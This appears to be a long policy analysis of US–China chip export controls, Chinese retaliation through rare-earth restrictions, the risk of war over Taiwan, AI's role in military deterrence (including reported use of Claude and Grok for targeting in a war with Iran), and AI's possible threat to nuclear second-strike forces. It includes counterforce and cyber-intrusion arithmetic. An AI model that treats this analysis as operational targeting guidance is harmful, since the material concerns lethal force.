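BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025 to stop companies on the Entity List and some other lists from buying through legally separate subsidiaries. The rule applied the parent's licence requirements to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least half. After six weeks, the United States suspended it in exchange for Beijing suspending its restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). AI chips for Chinese-owned subsidiaries still needed a licence under the 2023 rules, but listed companies could again buy many other goods through their subsidiaries.

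The exchange may still have been sensible. Rare-earth magnets go into missiles and fighter aircraft as well as cars, so Washington gave up one security benefit to protect another. But Beijing now has reason to think that other rules BIS justifies on national security grounds are also negotiable.

That belief affects what companies do. If a company thinks a control has the same chance *r* of ending each year, it expects the control to last 1/*r* years, which is two years if *r* is 50 per cent and ten years if it is 10 per cent. A Chinese manufacturer considering a substitute that takes five years to pay for itself would probably wait if it expected the control to last two years and build if it expected ten. A control that looks negotiable therefore gives the rival less reason to replace American goods, but it also gives buyers hope of getting them soon.

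China's 2024 ban on minerals exports to the United States contains two separate measures. One prohibits sales to American military users or for military purposes, and the other covers American buyers in general. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) confirms that China has suspended only the second. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund says in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the military prohibition remains in effect. China can therefore give up the general ban in negotiations without weakening the military one.

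American officials are divided over selling chips to China, so Beijing cannot easily tell which limits are permanent. Donald Trump's Commerce Secretary favours sales, while his Treasury Secretary is more hawkish. The day after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that he also suggested selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years.

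### Control of chokepoints

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained the source of this kind of leverage in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). International payments, data and goods tend to pass through a few hubs. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and institutions able to use that authority. It can cut a rival off from the hub (the "chokepoint effect") or learn about the rival from what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Their main cases were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

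American chip rules can both cut off access to technology and gather information about its users. BIS can cut a foreign factory off from American design software, and its November 2026 rule requires chip sellers to collect data centres' customer records. China's licences also give its officials information, because applicants have to explain who will use a material and for what.

China's share of supply varies greatly between materials. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) gives US Geological Survey estimates for 2025, in which China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, but only 36 per cent of its mined antimony. If China refuses to sell, buyers have almost no other source of gallium, but they can look elsewhere for antimony at a higher price.

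Chinese restrictions can also do damage sooner than US ones. A shortage of AI chips slows research over months or years, while a shortage of magnets can stop an assembly line within weeks. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it lacked magnets.

Using a chokepoint encourages customers to find other suppliers. Research on the 2018–2019 trade conflict, cited in Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026), found that American firms took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. Firms that have paid for an alternative often keep it after a restriction ends. Chinese chip buyers who move to Huawei may also stay there, so both governments risk weakening their own leverage each time they use it.

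### How China has retaliated

China responded to the first chip controls of October 2022 with a complaint to the World Trade Organization. Its later responses have been more forceful. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium, germanium and graphite, and the measures in the table followed.

| Date | American measure | Chinese measure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Controls on memory and more chipmaking tools | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States |
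| April 2025 | Tariffs on most of the world | Licences for seven rare earths |
| September and October 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Wider rare-earth controls, and new ones on some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology |
| November 2025 | Affiliates Rule suspended for a year | October controls and the general minerals ban suspended for a year |
| June 2026 | More Chinese companies on the Pentagon's list | Ban on sending dual-use goods to ten American companies |
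| August 2026 | New restrictions on Chinese goods | Tighter controls on drone parts for the United States |

There is therefore good evidence that export controls invite retaliation, but they are only one cause of it. China began requiring licences for some rare-earth exports in April 2025 in response to American tariffs. Its October measures came ten days after the Affiliates Rule and resembled American methods. They would have required licences even for some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value.

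These restrictions gave China bargaining power. The Straits Times credits them with helping make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war, and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule is direct evidence that Beijing could get Washington to suspend an export control. The truce, agreed in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, did not restore normal trade, since China kept its April licensing system.

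Both governments continued to retaliate during the truce, but on a smaller scale. The ten companies that China restricted in June 2026 included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, according to China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026). Washington has invested in both to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths, so restricting them could help Beijing preserve its chokepoint, but the article calls the measure largely symbolic. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describes the August measures as a response to American restrictions on products from cotton to drones in *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026).

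### The truce in November 2026

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments extended it by two months. BIS then extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule until 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). On 9 November, China did the same for its October 2025 controls, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports.

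A week later BIS announced the remote-access rule for foreign data centres. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two leaders, and it promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

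The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Their meeting produced little on trade. The table is based on AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

| Issue | Position after the meeting |
|---|---|
| Trade truce | No new extension; a decision likely at the G20 summit in Miami in December |
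| Tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, agreed in September | No start date |
| Rare earths | Shipments still far below their level before the 2025 trade war |
| Farm goods | China on course to buy the promised soybeans, but far behind on other purchases |
| Chips | No mention in the Chinese account |

The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" and to cooperate more on AI, but China's Foreign Ministry gave no details or timetable. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that Beijing had learned to keep its promises step by step. Delivering slowly gives Beijing something to withhold if Washington takes a harder line.

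China could have retaliated five days after the summit, when the suspension of its general minerals ban came up for renewal, but it extended the suspension until 27 January. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero had argued that new rare-earth restrictions would destroy the truce and that Beijing needed Trump to stop further American controls. Her explanation fits the decision, though Chinese officials have not confirmed it. Beijing may also be saving its strongest measures for the January negotiations.

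Relations worsened again soon afterwards. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. The rate matched the earlier agreement, but The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that Washington could double it if talks collapse. On 30 November China announced export controls on certain advanced robots and their components, citing national security. It did not present them as retaliation for the chip rule, and the timing alone does not prove a connection.

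Hours later, American agencies warned companies about Chinese decrees that could let Beijing seize the assets of multinationals that obey certain foreign export controls, according to Martin's *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*. A company with factories in China could then face American penalties for supplying a Chinese customer and Chinese penalties for refusing. China's Commerce Ministry replied that law-abiding foreign companies had no reason to worry, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

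On 4 December China's Foreign Ministry warned of a "technological iron curtain". Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* also reports that Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that could be used for hacking. China had still not reimposed the minerals measures it had suspended.

The truce ends on 10 January, the minerals suspension on 27 January, and the period for existing data centres to obtain American licences on 17 February. BIS will decide the licence applications case by case, so Washington could offer approvals in exchange for rare earths without formally changing the rule. Such a trade would make it harder to present the rule as a lasting denial.

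### Would a China without advanced chips attack Taiwan?

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be in a worse position later. The argument is that the controls could lead China to start one over Taiwan. They keep advanced chips from China while American forces and companies continue to use them, so Chinese leaders would conclude that the gap will grow and that an invasion will become harder each year. Washington could not reassure them, because no president can bind a later one. If Chinese leaders intend to take Taiwan eventually, they would then have a reason to do it soon.

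The political scientist Dale Copeland's work on trade and war supports one step of this argument. He argues that a state that depends on trade is more likely to fight if it expects to lose that trade than if it expects the trade to continue. His explanation depends on the future that leaders expect, which is the *V* term in the deterrence inequality, **sG − pC < V**.

In the invented example below, China has a 50 per cent chance of taking Taiwan (*s*), which is worth 100 to it (*G*). It sees a 90 per cent chance (*p*) of a punishment that would reduce its payoff by 50 (*C*). Attacking is therefore worth 50 − 45 = 5. Peace is worth 20, with 8 from advanced AI chips, 8 from ordinary Taiwanese chips and 4 from everything else.

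| Case | sG − pC | V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China can buy all chips | 5 | 20 | Holds back |
| No AI chips, but China trusts that ordinary chips will keep coming | 5 | 12 | Holds back |
| No AI chips, and China expects to lose ordinary chips next | 5 | 4 | Attacks |
| China can buy all chips, but a political crisis raises *G* to 150 | 30 | 20 | Attacks |

The American ban is the same in the second and third cases, which differ only in what restrictions China expects next. Assurance matters because it can change that expectation. A government that credibly promises to leave ordinary trade alone can deny AI chips at less risk than one that keeps adding restrictions.

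#### The precedent of 1941

Supporters of the preventive-war argument often point to Japan. In July 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets, which in practice cut off most of Japan's oil, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. Japan's leaders knew that their oil reserves were shrinking and that waiting would weaken the navy. This is evidence that an embargo can hasten a war.

But the differences between oil and chips weaken the comparison. A fleet uses up its oil, while a chip can work for years. The Chinese military could also meet its needs from a small share of the chips already in the country. Japan was fighting a war in China when the embargo began and had just occupied southern Indochina. One case under such different conditions is weak evidence of how likely an attack on Taiwan is.

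#### China's reliance on Taiwanese chips

Many people in Taiwan call the chip industry a "silicon shield". China spent about $385 billion on imported chips in 2024, more than on crude oil, and Taiwan is one of its main suppliers. The American rules still allow most of this trade. In 2025, for example, TSMC could lawfully make an advanced phone processor for the Chinese company Xiaomi.

An invasion would probably stop production at TSMC's factories even if they survived, because they need foreign engineers, chemicals and spare parts. Capturing them would therefore add little to *G*, and China would lose the chips it can still buy. The dependence is well documented, but no public record shows Chinese leaders rejecting an attack because of it, so the claim that it restrains Xi is an inference.

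Expanding the controls also weakens the deterrent effect of China's reliance on Taiwanese chips. A China with no access to those chips would lose less from a war that destroyed the factories, while the United States and its allies would lose a great deal. Chinese self-sufficiency in chips could have a similar effect. Selling China more chips might slow its progress toward self-sufficiency, but Beijing has itself limited imports of Nvidia's H200.

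#### Political motives

China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry. Its 2005 Anti-Secession Law allows force under three conditions, none of which concerns technology: Taiwan secedes, a major event leads towards secession, or Beijing decides that peaceful unification has become impossible.

The timing of China's military exercises also suggests that disputes over Taiwan raise the risk of war more than chip controls do. China held large drills around Taiwan in August 2022, after then US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island, and in May 2024, after President Lai Ching-te's inauguration. It held none of that size in direct response to the first chip controls in October 2022. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, he pressed him on Taiwan, and the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chip controls.

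This is the best available evidence that politics matters more than chip controls, but it has limits. Military exercises are signals, and leaders may send warships in response to a visit while the reasons for an invasion build up more slowly and in private. China has not attacked in the four years since the first controls, but that proves little about a danger that would grow over time.

The evidence does not support the claim that chip controls have made an attack more likely, but it does not rule out that much broader controls would. China has refused many American chips, which suggests it is not desperate for them. If its leaders expect Huawei to catch up, they should see more reason to wait.

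The timing of the controls' effects still leaves some risk. The controls are unlikely to weaken China's forces much before the 2030s, so they do little to lower *s* today, but *V* could fall at once if Beijing expects restrictions to keep tightening. Washington could reduce this risk by stating which goods it will keep selling, or by releasing older AI chips on a fixed schedule. Beijing would have reason to doubt such a promise. A new Congress takes office in January, and Democrats are signalling that they will push for strict chip controls, according to William Yang of the International Crisis Group, quoted by NDTV.

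## How can AI strengthen deterrence against these states?

Chip controls are meant to limit what a rival can do. AI in American forces could affect the deterrence inequality, sG − pC < V, more directly, by changing what a rival expects to happen if it attacks.

| Use of AI | How it could discourage an attack | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier warning | Defenders prepare in time, so surprise fails | Lowers *s* |
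| Many autonomous systems | The attacker has to get past thousands of cheap weapons | Lowers *s* |
| Faster planning | Defenders respond before the attacker has secured its gains, and retaliation does more damage | Lowers *s*, raises *C* |
| Automated cyber defence | Fewer intrusions succeed | Lowers *s* |
| Cyber retaliation | The attacker's own networks suffer | Raises *C* |
| Quicker attribution | The attacker is less likely to stay hidden | Raises *p* |
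| Faster military research | Better weapons and defences arrive sooner | Any of these, after a delay |

None of these raises *V*, the value of holding back, and some could lower it. Lonergan (2025) points out in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that very fast or automated punishment may be impossible to stop once it begins. A rival that doubts whether the United States could call off an attack has less reason to trust a promise that restraint will keep it safe.

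### OpenAI's framework

In a paper written for OpenAI three weeks before the war with Iran began, Pruet and colleagues divide AI's effects on international security into three pathways. AI may change how well states can use or resist force, which resources make them powerful, and how well they understand their rivals. The paper lists open technical questions under each pathway, such as whether AI will devise better strategies than people and whether governments will still be able to keep secrets. It does not predict when any of this will happen.

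The paper draws on interviews with 18 people, including former Pentagon and White House officials and the director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. None felt able to predict the outcome. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, described leaders torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers.

All 18 interviewees worked at American institutions, so the interviews are weak evidence of what would deter a planner in Beijing. One was the chief economist of OpenAI, which has a stake in military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, OpenAI is one of the companies recruited to replace Anthropic, which the government had barred after a dispute over how the military could use its models.

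### Warning and attribution

American forces already use AI for warning on the battlefield. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, cites a general who said AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That helps a crew survive, but deterring an invasion requires warning days or weeks ahead, and there is less evidence that AI can provide it. Pruet and colleagues cite studies in which AI forecast world events about as accurately as experts, but forecasting an election is easier than detecting a plan a government is trying to hide.

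Even a good warning may not deter an attack. The United States detected Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine in 2022 and published much of what it knew, but Russia invaded anyway. AI may also help states hide what they are doing. Lonergan cites the researcher Edward Geist, who thinks AI could make military deception more effective. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told OpenAI that enemies could also use AI to find American forces from patterns in how those forces operate.

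Attribution matters most for cyberattacks, because the attacker can often deny responsibility. The US government took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry, which locked computers around the world in May 2017. AI could compare an intruder's code and servers with those from earlier attacks much faster than human analysts, and companies that host models can search their own account records. There is little public evidence of how much time this saves. An attacker could also use a model to rewrite its code to resemble another group's. Some of the delay is also political, because a government may know who is responsible long before it is willing to reveal how it knows.

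### Autonomous systems and cheap drones

An invader would find thousands of small drones much harder to destroy in advance than a few dozen ships and airfields. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends, among other things, that the US military use AI for mass and deception.

The United States has some of these weapons in service. GovCIO Media's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said a new unit had launched one-way attack drones for the first time in the opening strikes on Iran. He did not say how autonomous the drones were. An earlier Pentagon programme, Replicator, was supposed to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but reportedly delivered hundreds.

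Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that cheap drones have eroded the American advantage because the US military still relies on expensive, crewed ships and aircraft. A Patriot interceptor costs roughly $4 million and an Iranian-designed Shahed drone perhaps $35,000, so an attacker can buy more than 100 drones for the price of one interceptor. The Pentagon wants 300,000 drones by 2027, while Ukraine expects to make 10 million in 2026 alone. Ferguson adds that Chinese manufacturers will make 8 million to 15 million drones this year, but his source is a set of statistics on DJI, which mainly sells camera drones to civilians.

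Ferguson thinks drones will favour large powers over small countries in the long run. He expects large powers to control huge numbers of them with AI running in data centres, and he thinks China will benefit most. Some of his judgements go further than the evidence. He wrote in June that the United States had lost the war with Iran, but the war was still going on in late November. He also ranked Russia as the worst placed of the major powers in AI, which is hard to reconcile with its recent progress in AI-guided drones.

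The effect of cheap drones on deterrence depends on who is defending. Taiwan could use them to sink landing craft, which would lower China's *s*, but China could use them against American ships and bases, which would make American help less likely to arrive in time and raise *s*.

### Faster planning and the war with Iran

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces chose many of their targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence. Some of what is known about Maven's AI models comes from officials' public statements, and some only from unnamed sources.

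On 11 March, Cooper said that his forces were using various advanced AI tools to search large amounts of data in seconds, and that people would always make the final decisions about what to strike (DefenseScoop). In a sworn statement in June, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with helping American forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours (Gungor, 2026, *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*). But Stanley was opposing a lawsuit that threatened the power supply of an xAI data centre, so he had a reason to emphasise how much the military needed the model.

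Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) summarises what anonymous sources told the *Washington Post* about the military's use of Anthropic's Claude. According to these sources, Maven and Claude together generated hundreds of possible targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The military had also used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* adds, citing the *Guardian*, that Palantir's system recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for strikes.

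The Business Times' *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how, exactly?* (2026) notes that nobody has disclosed whether "target identification" meant that Claude picked out locations or did something else. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*, the tools flag places of interest for analysts and do not choose targets independently. Public accounts also do not explain how Claude and Grok divided the work, or how often officers rejected a model's suggestion.

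#### Did AI make the campaign faster?

Officials have published three totals for targets struck, all of them rounded minimums. Subtracting each from the next gives the pace of the campaign.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 12 | 4,500 | About 410 |
| Days 13 to 38 | 7,500 | About 290 |

The opening day's strikes are weak evidence of fast planning, because planners had time to prepare the target list beforehand. Later strikes are a better test. According to the Arms Control Association, Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. But the pace of strikes fell as the war went on, which suggests that they had become limited by something other than planning, such as the supply of aircraft and bombs or the number of targets left. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026)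 cites reports that by July Cooper had told Washington the target list was mostly exhausted.

Faster targeting can also spread old mistakes. A strike on the first day hit a girls' school in Minab, reportedly killing between 156 and 175 people, most of them children. TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* describes preliminary findings that officers had used outdated intelligence. The school had been separate from the neighbouring military base since 2016, but military databases still listed the site as a target. It is still unclear whether AI contributed to the error.

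#### What can the war show about deterrence?

The United States and Israel started this war, so it did not test whether AI could deter Iran from attacking, but it does offer some evidence about retaliation. Early in the war, according to Air University, Cooper said that Iran's ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent since the first day and its drone attacks by 83 per cent. American strikes may have destroyed launchers, or Iran may have been saving its missiles. The declines do not show that Iran had decided to stop, and O'Connor reports that Iran was still attacking American forces almost nine months into the war.

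This may be partly because Iran's government had little reason to expect safety if it held back. The country was already under attack, and its supreme leader had been killed on the first day. Without an assurance of safety, faster punishment gave the government no added reason to stop. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

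The war showed Chinese planners how many targets American forces can hit in a day, and they may now expect a higher *C* in a war over Taiwan. But Iran could not stop American aircraft from operating over its territory, whereas China has far stronger air defences and can attack the bases those aircraft would use. China's defence ministry responded to the American use of AI by warning of a "technological runaway", but that warning is not evidence either way about whether Beijing has become more cautious.

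#### Planning several moves ahead

Pruet and colleagues describe a possible future advantage that depends less on speed than on planning depth, the number of successive decisions over which a planner can reliably foresee the consequences. For example, moving fuel north might look sensible for four decisions but leave a southern base helpless at the fifth. A planner that sees four decisions ahead would miss the danger, while one that sees six could avoid it or trap an opponent the same way. A small gain in depth could therefore suddenly open up new options. Nobody has shown publicly that AI can do this in a real campaign, where the enemy hides information and units do not always follow the plan.

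### Cyber defence and retaliation

Companies already use AI to find and repair flaws in their software, as Anthropic's early partners did with Mythos. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers in widely used software and fixed 43 of them.

Fixing most flaws may still leave an intruder with good odds, because one way in can be enough. If a network has *n* exposed machines and each has the same independent chance *x* of a serious unrepaired flaw, then:

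**chance of at least one way in = 1 − (1 − x)<sup>n</sup>**

With 50 machines and a 5 per cent chance of breaking into each, the intruder has a 92 per cent chance of finding a way in. Halving *x* lowers that chance only to 72 per cent, while cutting *x* to 0.5 per cent lowers it to 22 per cent. Automated defence therefore has to be thorough to reduce *s* much. It also has to reach hospitals and small suppliers, which often install patches late, and attackers can use similar models to look for the remaining flaws.

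Retaliation affects *C*. The strongest American models have completed simulated attacks on company networks, but there is little public information about their use in real American operations. The threat would also have to target something the rival's leaders value. In the National Institute for Public Policy's *Journal of Policy & Strategy* (2026), five nuclear policy specialists, most of them former officials, write that leaders in Moscow and Beijing most value the survival of their regimes, their security services, their key military forces and their arms industries. The specialists are arguing for a larger nuclear force, and the intelligence behind their claim is secret. If they are right, shutting down a few commercial websites would probably not deter either government.

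An attack on a regime's security services would do more damage, but its leaders might see it as an attempt to overthrow them. If they came to expect such an attempt whatever they did, *V* would fall. Past results also give reason to doubt that a general threat would work. Lonergan notes that the great powers have struggled to deter malicious cyber activity in general but have done better at deterring specific attacks in particular circumstances.

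### Faster military research

AI-assisted research could affect deterrence more than any existing weapon, but this is almost entirely a forecast. Pruet and colleagues give the example of better batteries, which would let cheap drones fly for longer and so strengthen deterrence by denial. The same research might also make submarines easier to find, which would matter for nuclear deterrence.

Experts disagree about how much AI will speed up science. Microsoft's chief executive hopes to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science if it makes good predictions from wrong theories, because researchers would keep those theories longer. Pruet and colleagues think the case for a large acceleration is getting stronger but admit there are very few measurements.

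Turning a discovery into a weapon also takes time. If a new system needs four years of research and eight years of testing and production, making the research ten times faster shortens the total from 12 years to 8.4. AI would save much more time if it also sped up testing and production, but work in factories and at test ranges is harder to speed up than calculations.

### The demonstration problem

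A capability deters a rival only if the rival believes it exists. This is harder to achieve with AI than with an aircraft carrier, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what the models inside it can do. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* reports that during the war with Iran, American fact sheets listed military equipment and then added that there were "special capabilities we can't list here!"

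The invented island example from the first section shows a disadvantage of secrecy. The rival expects a 60 per cent chance of success, with *G* = 100, *p* = 0.5, *C* = 60 and *V* = 20. The defender has a secret AI system that would cut that chance to 30 per cent.

| What the rival believes | *s* | sG − pC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has a 10% chance of existing | 0.57 | 27 | Attacks |
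| The system has a 50% chance of existing | 0.45 | 15 | Holds back |
| The system exists and cannot be countered | 0.30 | 0 | Holds back |
| The system exists, but a countermeasure mostly defeats it | 0.55 | 25 | Attacks |

With these numbers, the rival holds back once it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the system exists. The defender does not have to reveal everything, and a hint might be enough. But any government can hint at secret weapons it doesn't have, so the rival may ignore the hint until it sees proof.

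If a state proves it has a cyber weapon by revealing how it works, careful targets can protect themselves, and enemies can use the weapon against those that don't. In 2017 an unknown group published EternalBlue, an American tool for breaking into Windows computers. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many users had not installed it. North Korea used the tool in the WannaCry attack, and Russia used it weeks later in NotPetya, which began in Ukraine and spread worldwide.

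A government can reduce this problem by demonstrating a general skill without revealing a particular weapon. The British and American governments' public cyber tests already do this, since they reveal no secret flaw in a Chinese network. A state that can find new flaws quickly can also use one up in a demonstration and replace it. But rivals can gain the same skill, and Chinese models have recently matched earlier American results within months. Physical forces remain more useful after a demonstration. A rival that watches an exercise with 10,000 drones learns something about how to fight them, but it still has to deal with that many.

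### Does slow adoption limit the effect?

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told OpenAI that AI's effect on the military depends less on the technology than on how well the military can absorb it.

American forces have adopted AI fastest in targeting. CSET reports that an Army unit using Maven did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. The Decoder reports that Maven had more than 20,000 military users by May 2025. For two other tasks, resupplying artillery with ammunition and scheduling air operations, CSET found that the main obstacle was access to data. Much of the information was in individual units' slides and spreadsheets, where no shared system could read it. Planning a day's air operations still follows a decades-old 72-hour cycle.

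Other delays are physical. If planning takes two days and moving ships into position takes ten, instant planning reduces the total from twelve days to ten. That would do little to deter an attacker that expects to win within a week.

This supports Danzig's view, but the war with Iran also shows the limits of that view. American forces had adopted AI for targeting more fully than for almost anything else, yet they still ran short of useful targets before Iran stopped fighting, a problem that better adoption would not have solved.

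### How do the routes differ between the four states?

Denial matters most against China, because an invasion of Taiwan would depend on speed and on crossing at least 130 kilometres of sea. Early warning, large numbers of drones and fast planning could all lower *s*. But China is also the state best able to respond to each of these, because it has its own AI models, a large drone industry and forces close to the island.

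Russia seems willing to accept very heavy losses, so AI that slightly raises *C* may not change its decisions. Ferguson, relying largely on Ukrainian sources, puts Russian losses in Ukraine at 35,000 soldiers a month. AI-assisted defences in NATO countries bordering Russia would deter it more, since they would lower its chance of taking territory quickly. Russia's nuclear arsenal also makes the threat of large-scale American punishment less believable.

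Iran has no such arsenal, and the United States has already shown that it will strike. More speed adds little to that threat. Iran's calculation depends more on *V*, and Iran would need some reason to believe the attacks would end if it stopped its own. AI also gives Iran new options. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* describes an Anthropic report that an Iran-linked user tried to use Claude to target American naval forces.

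North Korea has few computers connected to the internet, so cyber retaliation has few targets. But its hackers and IT workers depend on mistakes by foreign cryptocurrency exchanges and employers. Automated defence and better identity checks would make each theft or false job application less likely to succeed, and neither requires a threat that might lead to war with a nuclear-armed state.

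## Could AI weaken nuclear deterrence?

The kind of software that helped American forces find targets in Iran could in principle help them find nuclear missiles in Russia, China or North Korea. Finding those missiles could make nuclear war more likely. If two states can each retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither gains by attacking first. But if one loses that second-strike capability, its rival may be tempted to strike, and the weaker state has a reason to fire early while it still can. In the deterrence inequality, a government that expects to lose its arsenal puts a very low value on waiting (*V*).

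Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the danger in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises on careers and global risks. They describe three ways to take away a rival's second strike. An attacker could destroy the weapons before launch, shoot down whatever survives, or cut the leadership off from its forces. They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable, but say they are very uncertain.

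Iran has no known nuclear weapon, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) does not list it among the nine nuclear-armed states. It therefore has no nuclear second-strike capability that AI could weaken.

### How many warheads would survive?

The table uses estimates of warhead stockpiles in January 2026 from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. It assumes that the attacker aims at every warhead, that each has the same independent chance *q* of being destroyed, and that the defender can launch whatever is left. With *N* warheads:

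**average number left = N × (1 − q)**

**chance that none is left = q<sup>N</sup>**

| State | Warheads | Left if *q* = 90% | Left if *q* = 99% | Chance that none is left if *q* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 440 | 44 | Practically zero |
| China | 620 | 62 | 6 | 0.2% |
| North Korea | 60 | 6 | 0.6 | 55% |

A 99 per cent success rate against Russia would still leave enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. Against North Korea, it would leave a 45 per cent chance that at least one warhead survived. To be 95 per cent sure that no warhead survived, an attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9 per cent against North Korea, 99.99 per cent against China and 99.999 per cent against Russia.

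Real arsenals differ from these assumptions. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the head of US Strategic Command counts about 2,600 of Russia's warheads as strategic. Destroying 99 per cent of those alone would leave 26. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, apart from their missiles, and may have no more than 34 with its operational forces. If a surprise attack destroyed 90 per cent of those, three or four would remain, and the warheads in storage would be of little use without missiles to carry them. China would be much less exposed if a crisis gave it time to load more. Warheads on the same submarine also survive or are lost together. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200, so missing one could make an otherwise successful attack fail.

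Strategists disagree about how much these differences matter. Many academics think even a few surviving warheads are enough to deter, so an AI system that raised the success rate from 90 to 99 per cent would change little. The US government has long taken another view, known as damage limitation, under which losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, better targeting makes American threats more believable even if it can't disarm Russia or China completely. It would also give Moscow and Beijing more reason to fear an attack.

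### Missiles in silos

A counterforce attack targets an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. A state can protect its missiles from such an attack by putting them in hardened silos or by hiding them. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is undermining both methods.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary published by Harvard's Belfer Center, offers its strongest evidence on the vulnerability of silos. It puts the chance that one American submarine-launched warhead would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and 90 per cent in 2017. An attacker firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 intact in 1985 but only 20 in 2017. Two warheads per silo would have left about two in 2017, provided that the warheads' failures were independent.

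Better guidance produced most of this improvement, so silos were vulnerable before the recent advances in AI. The question is whether AI can make hidden weapons vulnerable too. Lieber and Press expect states with small arsenals to have the most trouble protecting their weapons. They also recommend that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal, which would add to the pressure on those states.

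### Finding submarines

Nuclear weapons on submarines are the hardest to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines make less noise than the ocean around them. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

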